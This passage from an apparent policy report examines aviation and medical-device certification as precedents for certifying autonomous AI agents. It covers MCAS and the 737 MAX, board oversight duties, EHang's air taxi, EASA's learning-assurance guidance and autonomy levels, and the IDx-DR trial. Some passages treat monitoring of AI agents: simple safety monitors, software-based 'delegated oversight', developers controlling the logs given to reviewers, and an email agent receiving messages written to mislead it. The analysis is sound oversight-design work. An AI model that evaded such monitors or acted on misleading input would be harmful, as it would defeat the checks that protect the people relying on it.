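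When developers change approved software, they analyse what the change could affect and repeat the relevant checks. This process deals with "minor" updates more rigorously than any of the proposals for AI agents.

When Rushby wrote in 2011, investigators had not attributed any passenger crash to a software error. He thought the standard might explain this good record, but so might the industry's long experience, careful accident investigations and slow pace of change. Software did sometimes fail in flight, but essentially all of those failures came from wrong requirements, and none from programming errors.

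DO-178C's main limit is that it gives good evidence that software meets its requirements but much weaker evidence that the requirements are right. It also assumes that someone can write the requirements beforehand. For an agent told to "reduce our shipping costs", nobody has listed the actions it should take in each situation, so the code and tests have little to trace back to. Learned software adds a further difficulty because its lines of code do not map neatly onto requirements, as *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) observes.

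As a partial remedy, Rushby suggests adding a small, simple monitor that watches for violations of the aircraft's top-level safety requirements. When the monitor raises an alarm, other systems ignore the faulty one. Developers can check this monitor far more thoroughly than the complicated system it watches. The limits that block a T4 agent's actions in Hsu and colleagues' scheme do a similar job, and both the monitor and the limits need a safe state to fall back on.

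### One sensor

The 737 MAX was the twelfth variant of an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967. Boeing therefore applied for an amendment to an existing type certificate, and the FAA granted it in March 2017. Amendments are sensible in principle because they avoid re-examining parts that have not changed, but they direct attention to the parts that the applicant presents as new.

The MAX's larger engines made the plane less stable in some critical situations, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. When the nose rose too high, MCAS moved part of the tail to push the nose back down, without any command from the pilots.

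MCAS relied on one sensor to estimate the nose's position, measuring the angle at which the wing meets the air. The aircraft carried two of these sensors, but MCAS did not compare them. If the one it was using gave a false high reading, MCAS would push the nose down in level flight, and push it down again after the pilots pulled it back up.

The rule against single failures covers only failures that the manufacturer classes as catastrophic, and the class depends on what the pilots are supposed to do. If they can be counted on to recognise and correct a false activation, it counts as a nuisance or a serious burden, and the rule allows one bad sensor to cause it. Boeing's engineers assumed that pilots would respond quickly and correctly. The committee called their assumptions faulty, and its report covers a ten-second test scenario that one of Boeing's test pilots considered catastrophic.

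Boeing also made it harder for pilots to respond. It rejected an indicator light for MCAS, and references to the system disappeared from pilots' materials. An alert meant to warn crews when the two sensors disagreed did not work on many of the aircraft. Boeing wanted airlines to be able to move their existing 737 pilots to the MAX with computer lessons and no simulator sessions, and having to explain a new system to pilots put that plan at risk.

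On October 29, 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. A diver later died while searching for bodies. On March 10, 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 on board. In both cases the plane's flight-control software, MCAS, had acted on a false sensor reading.

MCAS responded to the reading it received as its designers had specified, so it does not appear to have had a coding error. The committee found, however, that it did not meet Boeing's own design requirements for it. The mistake was therefore a mismatch between what the aircraft needed and what the programmers were told to build, the kind of weakness Rushby had identified seven years before the first crash.

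### Boeing staff acting for the FAA

Boeing employees were responsible for much of the checking that might have caught this. The FAA lets approved companies do certification work on its behalf under its Organization Designation Authorization programme. Boeing has a unit of engineers and inspectors who legally represent the FAA but are employed and paid by Boeing, as View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX* explains.

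The practical case for delegation is strong. The FAA says its certification service has more than 1,300 engineers, inspectors, test pilots and other staff, who oversee nearly every kind of civil aircraft in the country. View from the Wing, an aviation blog that favours delegation, estimates that the FAA has roughly 400 certification engineers and that Boeing has 40,000 or more engineers. Rushby conceded that delegation can look like a conflict of interest, but argued that company insiders may know a system better than any visitor could. He worried more about outsourced software reviewed by outside consultants.

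One of the House committee's main themes was "conflicted representation", in which Boeing staff who were supposed to represent the FAA's interests sometimes failed to do so. Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* reported that the investigators also concluded that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA, airlines and pilots. Oversight of MCAS within the FAA was fragmented. The committee blamed both the FAA and Boeing, and described their relationship as regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees.

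Democratic staff wrote the report, and Republicans on the committee called it partisan. Whoever was to blame, its most troubling point is that both Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. If they were right, an aircraft can satisfy every rule and still have a fatal flaw, and a certificate is reliable only if the rules are adequate and the facts behind it are accurate.

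Oversight of outcomes was slow to help. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive to pilots, and the MAX kept flying until regulators grounded it after a second crash. The first crash showed that something was wrong, but its cause could still be disputed, and Boeing's explanation centred on the pilots. Anyone who plans to supervise AI agents by their outcomes should expect a similar dispute over the cause of the first serious failure.

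Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. The law requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including those that act without a pilot's command. It also restricts the FAA from delegating approval of critical design features until the agency has examined the assumptions about how people will respond. The 2024 guidance on section 25.1309 carries out another part of the Act, which calls for applicants to document failure modes and pilots' response times clearly. These measures address a weakness in the MCAS analysis, where an assumption about human response lowered the severity rating of a failure.

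### What the directors were supposed to do

Aviation law did not require Boeing's board of directors to approve the MAX's safety. But Boeing was incorporated in Delaware, where courts hold that company law requires directors to make a good-faith effort to oversee their company's central risks. The doctrine is named after *Caremark*, a 1996 case.

To win a *Caremark* claim, shareholders must show either that the directors set up no system for learning about the risk, or that they had one and consciously ignored its warnings. Showing bad judgement is not enough. In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021), Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn repeated the view that this is possibly the hardest kind of claim to win in corporate law.

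She nevertheless let the case against Boeing's directors proceed. She found that the shareholders had adequately alleged that the board had no mechanism for overseeing safety before the Lion Air crash, and that it ignored warning signs between the two crashes (The D&O Diary, 2021). According to the ruling, no board committee was directly responsible for the safety of Boeing's aircraft, and the full board did not discuss the subject regularly. The court dismissed the claims against the company's officers (Potter Anderson, *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*). The decision came before any trial and did not establish that the allegations were true.

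The shareholders had obtained the board's records before they sued, and where those records contained nothing about safety oversight, the judge was willing to infer that there had been none. The law firm Weil (2021) stressed this point to its clients. Directors who approve an AI agent would have a similar reason to keep minutes of what they asked and what they were told.

Another part comes from *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), an earlier case that the shareholders relied on, about an ice-cream maker whose products had caused deadly infections. Delaware's highest court held that following the food regulator's rules did not show that the board itself was overseeing food safety. A company therefore cannot simply treat the government's approval as its board's oversight, a principle that dual approval would turn into a requirement.

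The Boeing case settled before trial for $237.5 million, which JD Supra called staggering. Because the shareholders had sued on Boeing's behalf, the directors' insurers paid the money to Boeing. The threat of personal liability was real, as Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Boeing* (2021) emphasised, but the directors themselves did not pay. The duty also applies after the fact. It gives directors a reason to ask about safety, but it gives no one the power to stop a product because the directors have not asked.

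### Two approvals and one account

The FAA and Boeing's board were both supposed to catch a failure like this, but both depended on what Boeing's managers and engineers told them. The FAA learned about MCAS largely from Boeing's documents and from Boeing employees who acted as the FAA's representatives. According to the court, the directors waited for management to report safety problems to them, and management reported few.

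The FAA's own engineering guidance describes this kind of weakness. Two safeguards multiply each other's protection only when they can fail independently. Suppose a regulator and a board each miss one serious flaw in ten. If they investigate separately, about one flaw in a hundred gets past both. But if they rely on the same report, they both miss any flaw it omits. The second approval then has some value because it adds accountability, but it catches almost no additional flaws.

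The FAA made too little use of its own test pilots and engineers, while Boeing's board had hardly looked. A better board might have sought independent evidence, for example by talking directly to test pilots or having outside engineers carry out a review. The information existed, and House investigators, who could demand documents and heard from whistleblowers, collected an estimated 600,000 pages from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others.

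Dual approval of an AI agent would be vulnerable to the same problem, perhaps more so, because a developer typically controls the model, the test results and the logs. If the developer supplies all three to both the regulator and its own board, the agent has in effect had one review. At least one of the two bodies would need evidence the developer did not choose, such as results from tests that body ran itself or raw logs stored outside the developer's control.

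### Delegation since the crashes

After the crashes, the FAA continued to delegate but took back one task, issuing airworthiness certificates for newly built aircraft. It did this for the MAX in 2019 and for the larger Boeing 787 in 2022, after quality problems on the 787 production line. FAA officials tried to return the task in 2023, but the plan stalled after a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight in January 2024. According to View from the Wing, the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the officials had no objective criteria for returning the task and had relied on only three inspections for the 787.

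The FAA was more careful the next time it delegated certification work to Boeing. In May 2025 it renewed Boeing's general authorisation for three years. From September 29, 2025, Boeing and the agency issued airworthiness certificates in alternating weeks (FAA, 2025). After eight months the FAA compared the results and found that both had identified similar production problems. It therefore returned the task to Boeing for all 737 MAX and 787 aircraft from July 20, 2026, but kept its own inspections and audits (FAA, 2026).

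Alternating weeks are a clever way to test a delegate, and a regulator could do something similar for AI agents by checking a random share of a private certifier's cases itself. But the comparison covers production, so it can only reveal aircraft that differ from the approved design. It would not have caught MCAS, which was part of that design.

The FAA now does more of the design certification work itself. When it approved the MAX-7, a smaller variant, in August 2026, it said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments, crew alerts and human factors (FAA, 2026). It had also required changes to the flight-control software, the alerting system and the engines' anti-ice system. The review took almost a decade. An AI developer that replaces its model every few months could not wait that long, and a regulator trying to move faster would be under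 pressure to delegate again. Boeing still needs approval for the 737-10 and the 777-9, and in autumn 2026 it appointed Doug Ackerman to review how it handles certification, according to Airways Magazine's *Boeing Taps Ackerman to Review Aircraft Certification*.

The FAA has also extended its requirements from aircraft to the companies that make them. FAA's *Safety Management Systems* (2024) requires manufacturers with production certificates, along with charter and air-tour operators, to run a formal system for finding hazards, reducing risks and checking that the measures work. Scheduled airlines already had to do this. Inspectors at Boeing's factories now assess how well its system works and whether employees feel able to report problems. A regulator can learn from these assessments whether problems get reported within a company, which neither the type certificate nor Boeing's board established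 before 2018. But the company still runs the system and writes most of its records, so the FAA's inspectors have to keep comparing those records with what they see in the factory.

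## Aircraft without pilots and software that learns

Boeing's safety analysis for the 737 MAX relied on pilots to notice when MCAS activated wrongly and to correct it. The maker of an aircraft with no pilot on board has to show instead that the aircraft and the people on the ground can cope with failures. One such aircraft, the EH216-S from the Chinese company EHang, already has a government's certificates. It is small and electric, seats two passengers and takes off vertically on 16 rotors.

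### How China certified the EH216-S

The Civil Aviation Administration of China (CAAC) accepted EHang's application in January 2021 and issued special conditions, which are requirements for one unusual type of aircraft, in February 2022. In a paper for the UN aviation agency ICAO, the CAAC described this approach as part of a new strategy based on the risks of the operation.

The conditions run to 32 pages (AIN, 2022). They cover flight performance, structures, construction, propulsion, onboard systems, the data link and the ground control station (AviationPros, *CAAC Formally Adopts Special Conditions for EH216-S AAV Type Certification*, 2022). The CAAC therefore examined the equipment for people on the ground as well as the aircraft.

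EHang seems to have had some influence on the rules. A company release carried by 50skyshades credits the conditions to the expertise of the CAAC, EHang and other specialists. Such influence is hard to avoid when one company knows the most about a new machine. The first regulator to certify an AI agent would probably need the developer's help too, but a developer that helps write the requirements can leave out the ones it would fail.

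CGTN (2023) reported that the aircraft made more than 40,000 test flights during the process and completed its final tests in August 2023. It received its type certificate in October. By spring 2025 EHang had every certificate it needed for series production and commercial operation, according to *Ehang absolviert ersten öffentlichen Flug mit neuem Flugtaxi VT-35* (2026). The EH216-S thus has Chinese counterparts of all the approvals behind an American airline flight except the crew licence, or four of the five.

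### A route chosen before take-off

The aircraft, which EHang calls autonomous, flies routes that people have set in advance. It followed pre-programmed routes in Hong Kong in August 2026, according to EHang (2026). Africanews' *Japan* (2026) reported that it also did so in a demonstration in Japan that November, when it carried one passenger 380 metres along a runway. The aircraft has a range of about 30 kilometres, a flight time of about 25 minutes and a top speed of 130 kilometres an hour, according to company filings cited in Soha's *Taxi bay Trung Quốc sắp thử ở Hà Nội*.

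So the automation in EHang's aircraft looks mostly fixed. It might include a learned function, but EHang did not list machine learning among the subjects when it announced the special conditions, and the aircraft does not appear to choose where it goes. It resembles the T4 agents that Hsu and colleagues describe, which act without approval but only within limits that someone has already tested. That probably made it easier to certify, because people make the most open-ended decisions before take-off, when an inspector can still check them.

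### Certified, but not yet selling tickets

The certificates have not been enough to open an ordinary air taxi service. In Hefei, EHang flies from a park, and people can book flights through an app. 吴 (2026) reported in *商业化审批延后，亿航智能撤回全年营收指引* that in mid-July 2026 the site still had no approval to sell tickets to the public. According to Soha, the site had four aircraft and in August was carrying mainly invited guests. EHang (2026) nevertheless described its flights in Hefei and Guangzhou as "routine commercial trial services".

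At the end of June, a piloted light sport aircraft with no direct connection to EHang had a serious accident in China. Regulators grew more cautious about the whole industry, and EHang's chief executive, Hu Huazhi, said this delayed the approval for Hefei. The company then withdrew its revenue forecast for the year. Hu told investors that certification is only an entry ticket to operation, which fairly summarizes the difference between a certificate and a permit. *EHang Aktie* (2026), an article for investors, reports that regular paid flights in China were still developing more slowly than hoped in late November.

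EHang's safety record is good but short. In August 2026 the company counted nearly 100,000 safe flights by the EH216 series, which would total about 42,000 hours even if every flight had lasted the full 25 minutes. After *n* hours without an accident, a standard statistical rule gives 95 per cent confidence that the true accident rate is below 3 in *n*. For EHang that is about 1 in 14,000 hours, while the FAA's limit for any single catastrophic failure in an airliner's systems is 1 in a billion hours. A looser limit may be appropriate for a small aircraft on a short route. Still, 100,000 safe flights provide little evidence about the rate of rare disasters, and the same is true of an AI agent's successful missions.

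EHang also wants to use its Chinese certificates abroad. Sri Lanka and Vietnam have joined its programme to help foreign regulators approve the aircraft in months instead of years. This saves work, but a foreign approval would then rest on the same evidence as the Chinese one.

### Why learned software is hard to trace

A fixed route does not help an aircraft that meets another aircraft unexpectedly. European regulators have considered machine learning for a camera system that spots nearby traffic. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists this use with visual landing and the detection of obstacles on drone delivery pads.

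Under DO-178C, engineers would break "detect approaching aircraft" into smaller requirements until each one matched a few lines of code. They can't do this with a neural network, because it learns the task from many labelled images. Training adjusts millions of numbers until the network's answers match the labels. Nobody wrote a requirement for any of those numbers, and an inspector can't tell what any one of them is for.

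The coverage tests also lose most of their value. A network typically puts every image through the same series of multiplications, so a single test can run nearly all of the code without showing whether the network would detect a white aircraft in front of a white cloud.

SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* explains why the existing standards do not reliably work for AI. It was written by a joint committee of SAE, a standards body in the United States, and EUROCAE, a standards body in Europe. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) takes a similar view in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific regulators, noting that a model's behaviour cannot be separated from the data and training that produced it.

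### Checking the data instead of the code

EASA's answer, proposed in 2021, is "learning assurance", which moves the burden of proof onto the data and the training (Aviation Today, 2021). For the traffic camera, the developer would explain how it chose and labelled the images and show that they represent the conditions the aircraft will meet. It would then test the network on images not used in training and check that small disturbances, such as glare or a dirty lens, do not change its output.

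This only makes sense if someone has defined the conditions. EASA calls this definition an operational domain. The camera's domain might be daylight, visibility above five kilometres and altitude below a certain limit. A more detailed version for the learned component alone might add the angle of the sun and the size in pixels of the smallest aircraft the network has to find.

EASA's latest guidance treats the domain as a substitute for traceability, according to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the guidance's opening chapters. The substitute is weaker because a domain shows only that the developer expected the situation, whereas a trace links a piece of software to the reason it exists. The network can still be wrong in expected conditions, such as a clear day at the right altitude.

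Testing can't close the gap either. If a network missed nothing in 10,000 independent test images, the same rule as before would show only that it misses fewer than about 3 in 10,000. EASA accepts that nobody can verify every behaviour of a learned system and aims instead to bound and manage the uncertainty. In practice, a learned function that could cause a catastrophe would need something else to catch its mistakes.

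The draft guidance requires more evidence the more harm a failure could do. It would also let a board at EASA lower the required assurance by one level if an AI system demonstrably makes flying safer overall, though never for the most catastrophic failures. This idea is new for aviation, and it makes sense because strict rules can keep out a system that would save lives. But the developer would supply much of the evidence of benefit, so the exception for catastrophic failures is important. Developers could also gather real-world evidence in "shadow operations", where a system runs alongside normal operations.

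### EASA's levels

EASA also grades AI systems by how much authority people give them. The sublevels in this table follow mefby's account of the June 2026 draft.

| Level | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information in the background | Have no direct contact with it |
| 1A | Sharpens what a person perceives | Make every decision |
| 1B | Helps a person choose a decision or action | Make every decision |
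| 2A | Acts to help a person reach their goal | Oversee it and can override it at any time |
| 2B | Works with a person towards a shared goal | Oversee it and can override it at any time |
| 3A | Decides and acts with full authority | Step in from a distance when it alerts them |
| 3B | Decides and acts with full authority | Nothing during the operation |

The EH216-S would be close to Level 3A if its software counted as AI and its ground staff stepped in only when alerted. A serious weakness of Level 3A is that the system has to detect when something is wrong. MCAS treated a false reading as true, and a 3A system that did the same would not alert anyone.

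For systems with no person involved, the draft suggests "delegated oversight", in which separate software does the monitoring a person would otherwise do. This is close to the simple monitor that Rushby recommended, and it works best when the monitor's task is simple, such as keeping an aircraft above a minimum height. A monitor that has to judge whether a whole flight is going well may need machine learning of its own, which somebody would then have to certify too. The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems. EASA intends delegated oversight to satisfy this requirement, but it is not obvious that oversight by software can.

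EASA has pushed back the date by which it expects fully autonomous airliners. In an early roadmap, it foresaw the possibility of such aircraft by 2035, with final rules for Level 3, the top level, by 2028, according to Aviation Week's *Certifying Artificial Intelligence Is Key To Automating Air Mobility*. By 2024 the date for the airliners had moved to around 2050, according to *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* (Weitering, 2024).

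### Where the rules stand

None of this is binding yet. The proposal closest to becoming law is NPA 2025-07, published by EASA in November 2025, which proposes general standards for trustworthy AI in aviation. It covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them, so it stops at Level 2. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet responded to them in September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will apply these standards to particular areas of aviation.

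Level 3 appears only in the draft guidance, Proposed Issue 03 of EASA's AI concept paper. When it released the draft, EASA (2026) explained that Level 3 would allow operations in which the human user is remote or absent. Comments closed on August 12, 2026. The draft gives developers objectives to work towards, but meeting them would not entitle anyone to a certificate.

The SAE and EUROCAE committee, formed in 2019, is writing an industry standard called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. The standard could do for machine learning what DO-178C does for ordinary software. It covers how to develop and assure equipment that contains machine learning, but it does not set out a scale of autonomy. In August 2025 the committee was aiming to publish in June 2026, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). EUROCAE now lists the standard as a draft with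 a target date of December 31, 2026.

The United States has published less. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (July 2024) sets out principles and priorities because the industry had no method for assuring the safety of AI, according to Unmanned Airspace's *FAA’s initial roadmap for AI safety assurance*. The FAA wants to proceed in small steps and treat AI as a tool, not a human, according to The Air Current. The roadmap gives no dates for milestones, so a company that wants to replace a crew with AI cannot tell from it when the FAA might allow that. In June 2026, the FAA and EASA agreed to align their approval routes for advanced technologies and speed up the introduction of automated flight decks, according to AVweb's *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (2026).

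### Language models

The AI agents that a top-tier certificate would cover mostly run on large language models, and aviation's rules barely apply to them. NPA 2025-07 stops at Level 2, so it would not cover an agent that works alone. The title of ARP6983/ED-324 does not exclude language models, which are a form of machine learning, but the standard is for aircraft systems and equipment, not office agents. The FAA's principles are too general to give language model developers a method to follow.

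Proposed Issue 03 goes furthest. It includes language models and allows some use of off-the-shelf ones, but only with careful testing and strict limits on how much harm a failure could do. It covers AI built for specific jobs, and EASA considers general-purpose intelligence impossible to certify at present.

The operational domain is likely to be the hardest part to carry over to AI agents. A camera's domain consists of conditions engineers can measure, such as visibility and altitude. An agent that handles a company's email could receive almost any sentence, including one a stranger wrote to mislead it. There is no obvious way to show that a set of test messages represents all of these. A developer could make more progress by restricting what the agent can do, since a list of permitted payments is much easier to write than a list of possible emails.

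EASA has a simpler test for AI tools that aviation companies use in their own work, such as software that helps engineers prepare certification documents. A tool may need no approval of its own if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output in a safety-related activity without that check, the tool should meet a qualification standard that matches the risk. Under this test, a language model that drafts a maintenance plan for an engineer to verify could be exempt, but an agent that ordered the repairs itself would need approval.

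## The first autonomous diagnostic device: IDx-DR

American medical law, like EASA's test for AI tools, treats software differently if somebody can check its work. Congress exempted some programs that advise doctors from the rules on medical devices, but only if the doctor can independently review the basis for the advice, as Mondaq's *Ringing In The New Year With Digital Health* (2026) explains. Programs that analyse medical images do not qualify, so IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the back of the eye, needed authorisation from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA granted it on April 11, 2018. IDx-DR was the first autonomous diagnostic AI system in any field of medicine to receive FDA authorisation.

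IDx-DR detects diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina from diabetes that can cause blindness. Early treatment works well, but fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have eye examinations as often as they should. To use IDx-DR, an assistant at a family doctor's practice takes two photographs of each eye and uploads them. The software first checks that the photographs are clear enough. Separate detectors then search for different signs of the disease, such as bleeding and tiny bulges in the blood vessels, and another component combines their findings into a result. Most of the detectors are neural networks, so nobody can trace their inner workings to written requirements, but each looks for a sign that an eye doctor would recognise.

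IDx-DR is a useful precedent for the highest tier because no person checks its reading of the images. It is not an AI agent, though, because it performs one fixed task and cannot act on the result.

### A trial in ordinary clinics

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial that provided the main evidence. Between January and July 2017, the trial enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care practices. Staff who had never photographed an eye before operated the system at each practice after four hours of training. Certified photographers then took wider and more detailed images of the same patients. Expert readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded these images without seeing the software's results.

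| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Share of people with the disease whom the device flags | Share of people without the disease whom the device clears |
| Target | 85% | 82.5% |
| Level the trial had to rule out | 75% | 77.5% |
| Result | 87.2% | 90.7% |
| 95% confidence interval | 81.8% to 91.2% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

The researchers set the targets in advance with advice from the FDA. Both results exceeded the targets, but the formal test of success only required ruling out the lower levels. The true sensitivity could still be below the 85 per cent target, since the confidence interval starts at 81.8 per cent.

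The device missed 25 of the 198 people who had more than mild retinopathy. It did better when photographs showed a threat to sight, flagging 37 of 38 people. In earlier studies, eye specialists who examined patients directly found between 33 and 73 per cent of cases. The device found a larger share, but the comparison is loose because the trial did not test doctors on the same patients.

Abràmoff and colleagues could fully analyse only 819 of the 892 people who completed the procedures. The Wisconsin centre had no complete grading for 40 of the others. If the device had been wrong about all 40, its sensitivity would have been 80.7 per cent, still high enough to pass. The device gave no result for the remaining 33 because their photographs were too poor, and 10 of them had the disease.

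An almost identical version of IDx-DR had reached 97 per cent sensitivity on a laboratory set of images. Sensitivity in the trial was ten percentage points lower, partly because beginners took the photographs and partly because the experts had better images to compare them with. Anyone certifying an AI agent should expect a similar gap between its benchmark scores and its performance in use. The evidence for medical agents still comes mostly from the laboratory. *Agentic AI in medicine* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 557 studies and found mainly public benchmarks, simulations, old records and small expert evaluations.

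How far a clinic can trust a result also depends on how common the disease is among its patients. In the trial, 73 per cent of the people whom IDx-DR flagged had the disease, and 96 per cent of those it cleared did not. But the researchers had recruited extra high-risk patients, and 24 per cent of all the patients analysed had the disease. At a clinic where only 100 of 1,000 patients had it, IDx-DR, with the same accuracy, would flag about 87 of them, along with about 84 of the 900 patients without it. Nearly half of its referrals would be false alarms, compared with 27 per cent in the trial.

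IDx, which makes the device, paid for the trial and is listed among the authors' affiliations. To limit its influence, an outside firm locked the software before the trial began and denied IDx access to both the software and the results until the data were final. A second firm managed the data and audited the sites. The FDA therefore received evidence that IDx had paid for but could not quietly alter. Neither the FAA nor Boeing's board had such evidence for MCAS.

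### What the authorisation covers

The FDA authorised IDx-DR for adults with diagnosed diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy, and only for use with the Topcon NW400 camera. According to Retinal Physician's *FDA approves first AI device to detect diabetic retinopathy*, the software can give one of two results. A positive result sends the patient to an eye specialist, and a negative one advises another screening in 12 months. If the photographs are too poor, the software gives no result, and doctors must retest the patient or make a referral. This fallback is a safe state of the kind that Hsu and colleagues require for T4 agents.

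A narrow device can miss things that a specialist would notice. In the trial, 11 people had an enlarged feature of the optic nerve that can indicate glaucoma, and the software did not flag 6 of them because it was not designed to. The FDA requires a warning that IDx-DR does not screen for glaucoma, and people with diabetes still need that check.

The FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, explains why the agency accepted the remaining errors. A false alarm leads to an eye examination that the patient should have had anyway. A missed case is more serious, but retinopathy usually progresses slowly, so a later screening may catch it. This reasoning depends on people usually being able to correct the errors in time, so it would not support an agent that gives a drug or transfers money, even if the agent were equally accurate.

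The manufacturer, not the clinician, assumes contractual liability for IDx-DR, an arrangement that *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls innovative but exceptional. It makes sense because a family doctor who cannot read a retinal image cannot catch the software's mistakes. But the FDA's rules for this type of device do not require it. A contract also only settles whether the company or the clinic pays, so a patient who loses their sight might still sue the doctor.

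### Routes to market and duties after sale

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk, from Class I (lowest) to Class III (highest). Most devices that need FDA review before sale take one of three routes.

| Route | Typical use | What the maker has to show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | A device similar to one already legally on the market | The new device is substantially equivalent to the older one |
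| De Novo | A new type of device with low or moderate risk | General rules, with special ones for the type if necessary, can reasonably assure safety and effectiveness |
| Premarket approval | A Class III device | Scientific evidence reasonably assures that this particular device is safe and effective |

A new type of device goes into Class III by default, whatever its risk. The De Novo route lets its maker request a lower class and also opens the easier 510(k) route to later devices, according to RAPS (2018), a society of regulatory professionals. IDx applied on January 12, 2018, and three months later the FDA put IDx-DR in Class II and set "special controls" for all software of its type. These require clinical testing under realistic conditions, a training programme for operators, published accuracy figures and a protocol for handling changes.

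The first applicant's evidence therefore shapes the rules for its competitors, much as EHang's aircraft shaped China's special conditions. The FDA limited this advantage by requiring later makers to provide their own clinical data. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three prospective studies of a competitor's device, AEYE-DS, with more than 1,200 patients.

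Usually a certificate records a finding and a separate permit grants permission. An FDA authorisation does both, and it comes with continuing duties. Makers must register every year, list their devices, label them accurately and run a quality system. They must also report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA, which can order a recall if a device is dangerous.

Such reports are a poor way to discover that a screening device has become less accurate. When IDx-DR misses a case, the patient goes home with a reassuring result, and nobody may notice the mistake for years. The company's server logs every transaction, but the special controls do not require an outsider to verify those logs, although the FDA has separate rules on electronic records. To supervise the device by its outcomes, an organisation would have to send some of the patients who test negative to a specialist,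 or have experts reread a random sample of the images.

### Approving changes in advance

Improvements made to software after authorisation can introduce new errors. IDx-DR's change protocol specifies which changes are large enough to require a new 510(k). In 2021 the FDA cleared an update based on the original trial because the changes did not affect clinical performance, according to Innolitics. But the company, by then called Digital Diagnostics, tested a later version with a handheld camera that takes one picture per eye in a new study at eight practices in 2023, as *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* reports.

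A predetermined change control plan lets a maker release certain significant changes to a device without a new submission. Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve such plans in 2022. According to *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026), the agency's guidance on plans for AI devices is final, but its broader guidance on managing these devices over their lifetime is still a draft. A plan describes the intended changes, sets out how the maker will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device.

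Suppose a company's plan for its eye-screening software allows retraining on more photographs from the same camera. The plan requires a test on 1,000 patients whose images the developers have never seen. The new version must reach 87 per cent sensitivity and 90 per cent specificity and not get worse for any listed age or ethnic group. If it scores 89 and 91 per cent and passes the group checks, the company can record the results and release it. If sensitivity falls to 85 per cent, the company must keep the old version in use.

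Training the program to detect glaucoma as well would fall outside the plan, however accurate the program was, because it would give the device a new medical purpose. The company would need a new FDA submission with evidence about glaucoma.

For autonomy certificates, Feng and colleagues left open who decides whether an update is minor. Under plans of this kind, the regulator would decide beforehand, and the developer would only have to show that it followed the agreed procedure. This works best when the developer can predict its changes and control when they happen. Many AI agents run on another company's language model, which that company may update on its own schedule. An agent's developer could keep using a fixed version, if the supplier offers one, or repeat the agreed tests before each switch to a new version.

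### When both the FDA and a review board must agree

In medicine, dual approval applies mainly to experiments. Researchers need approval from both the FDA and an institutional review board before they begin a study of a "significant risk" device, meaning one that could seriously harm participants. Many implants and life-support machines qualify, and a diagnostic device can too if a wrong result would be dangerous enough. Studies of less risky devices usually need only the board's approval. The published account of the IDx-DR trial reports review-board approval for every site and FDA advice on the design, but doesn't mention formal FDA approval of the study.

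| | FDA | Institutional review board |
|---|---|---|
| Main concern | Whether the device and the study plan are sound enough to justify the risk | Whether the study treats its participants ethically |
| Evidence | Earlier tests, manufacturing details and the study plan | The study plan, consent forms and recruitment methods |
| Power during the study | Can withdraw approval | Reviews the study regularly and can suspend it |
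| Conflicts of interest | Federal ethics rules restrict employees' financial ties to the industry | Members with a conflicting interest cannot take part in the review, except to answer questions |

Both reviews weigh risks against benefits, but each can catch problems that the other is more likely to miss. FDA engineers might find that a battery can overheat, while a board might object that the consent form hides this from patients. A board needs at least five members, including one whose main concerns are not scientific and one with no other connection to the institution. If the board rejects a study, the hospital's managers cannot overrule it. This makes the board more independent than a company's directors, who have a duty to the business that hopes to sell the product.

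The rules have two weaknesses. Both bodies rely heavily on documents from the study's sponsor, so an omission can mislead both, as it did with the 737 MAX. Commercial review boards also charge for their work, and a board that often refuses studies might lose customers. The 2023 study of the handheld camera used a commercial board, Advarra, though there is no sign that its review was lax. A dual-approval rule for AI agents would be stronger if developers could not choose their own review board.

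The requirement for dual approval also usually ends with the experiment. Once the results are in, the FDA alone decides whether the company can sell the device. The exception is a device for a rare condition that the FDA allows onto the market under a humanitarian exemption. A review board or local committee must also approve that device's use at each hospital, even for routine treatment, unless there is an emergency. A certificate for AI agents that required two approvals for routine use would therefore have a precedent in medicine, but it would go beyond what the FDA requires for most devices.

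### Generative and agentic devices

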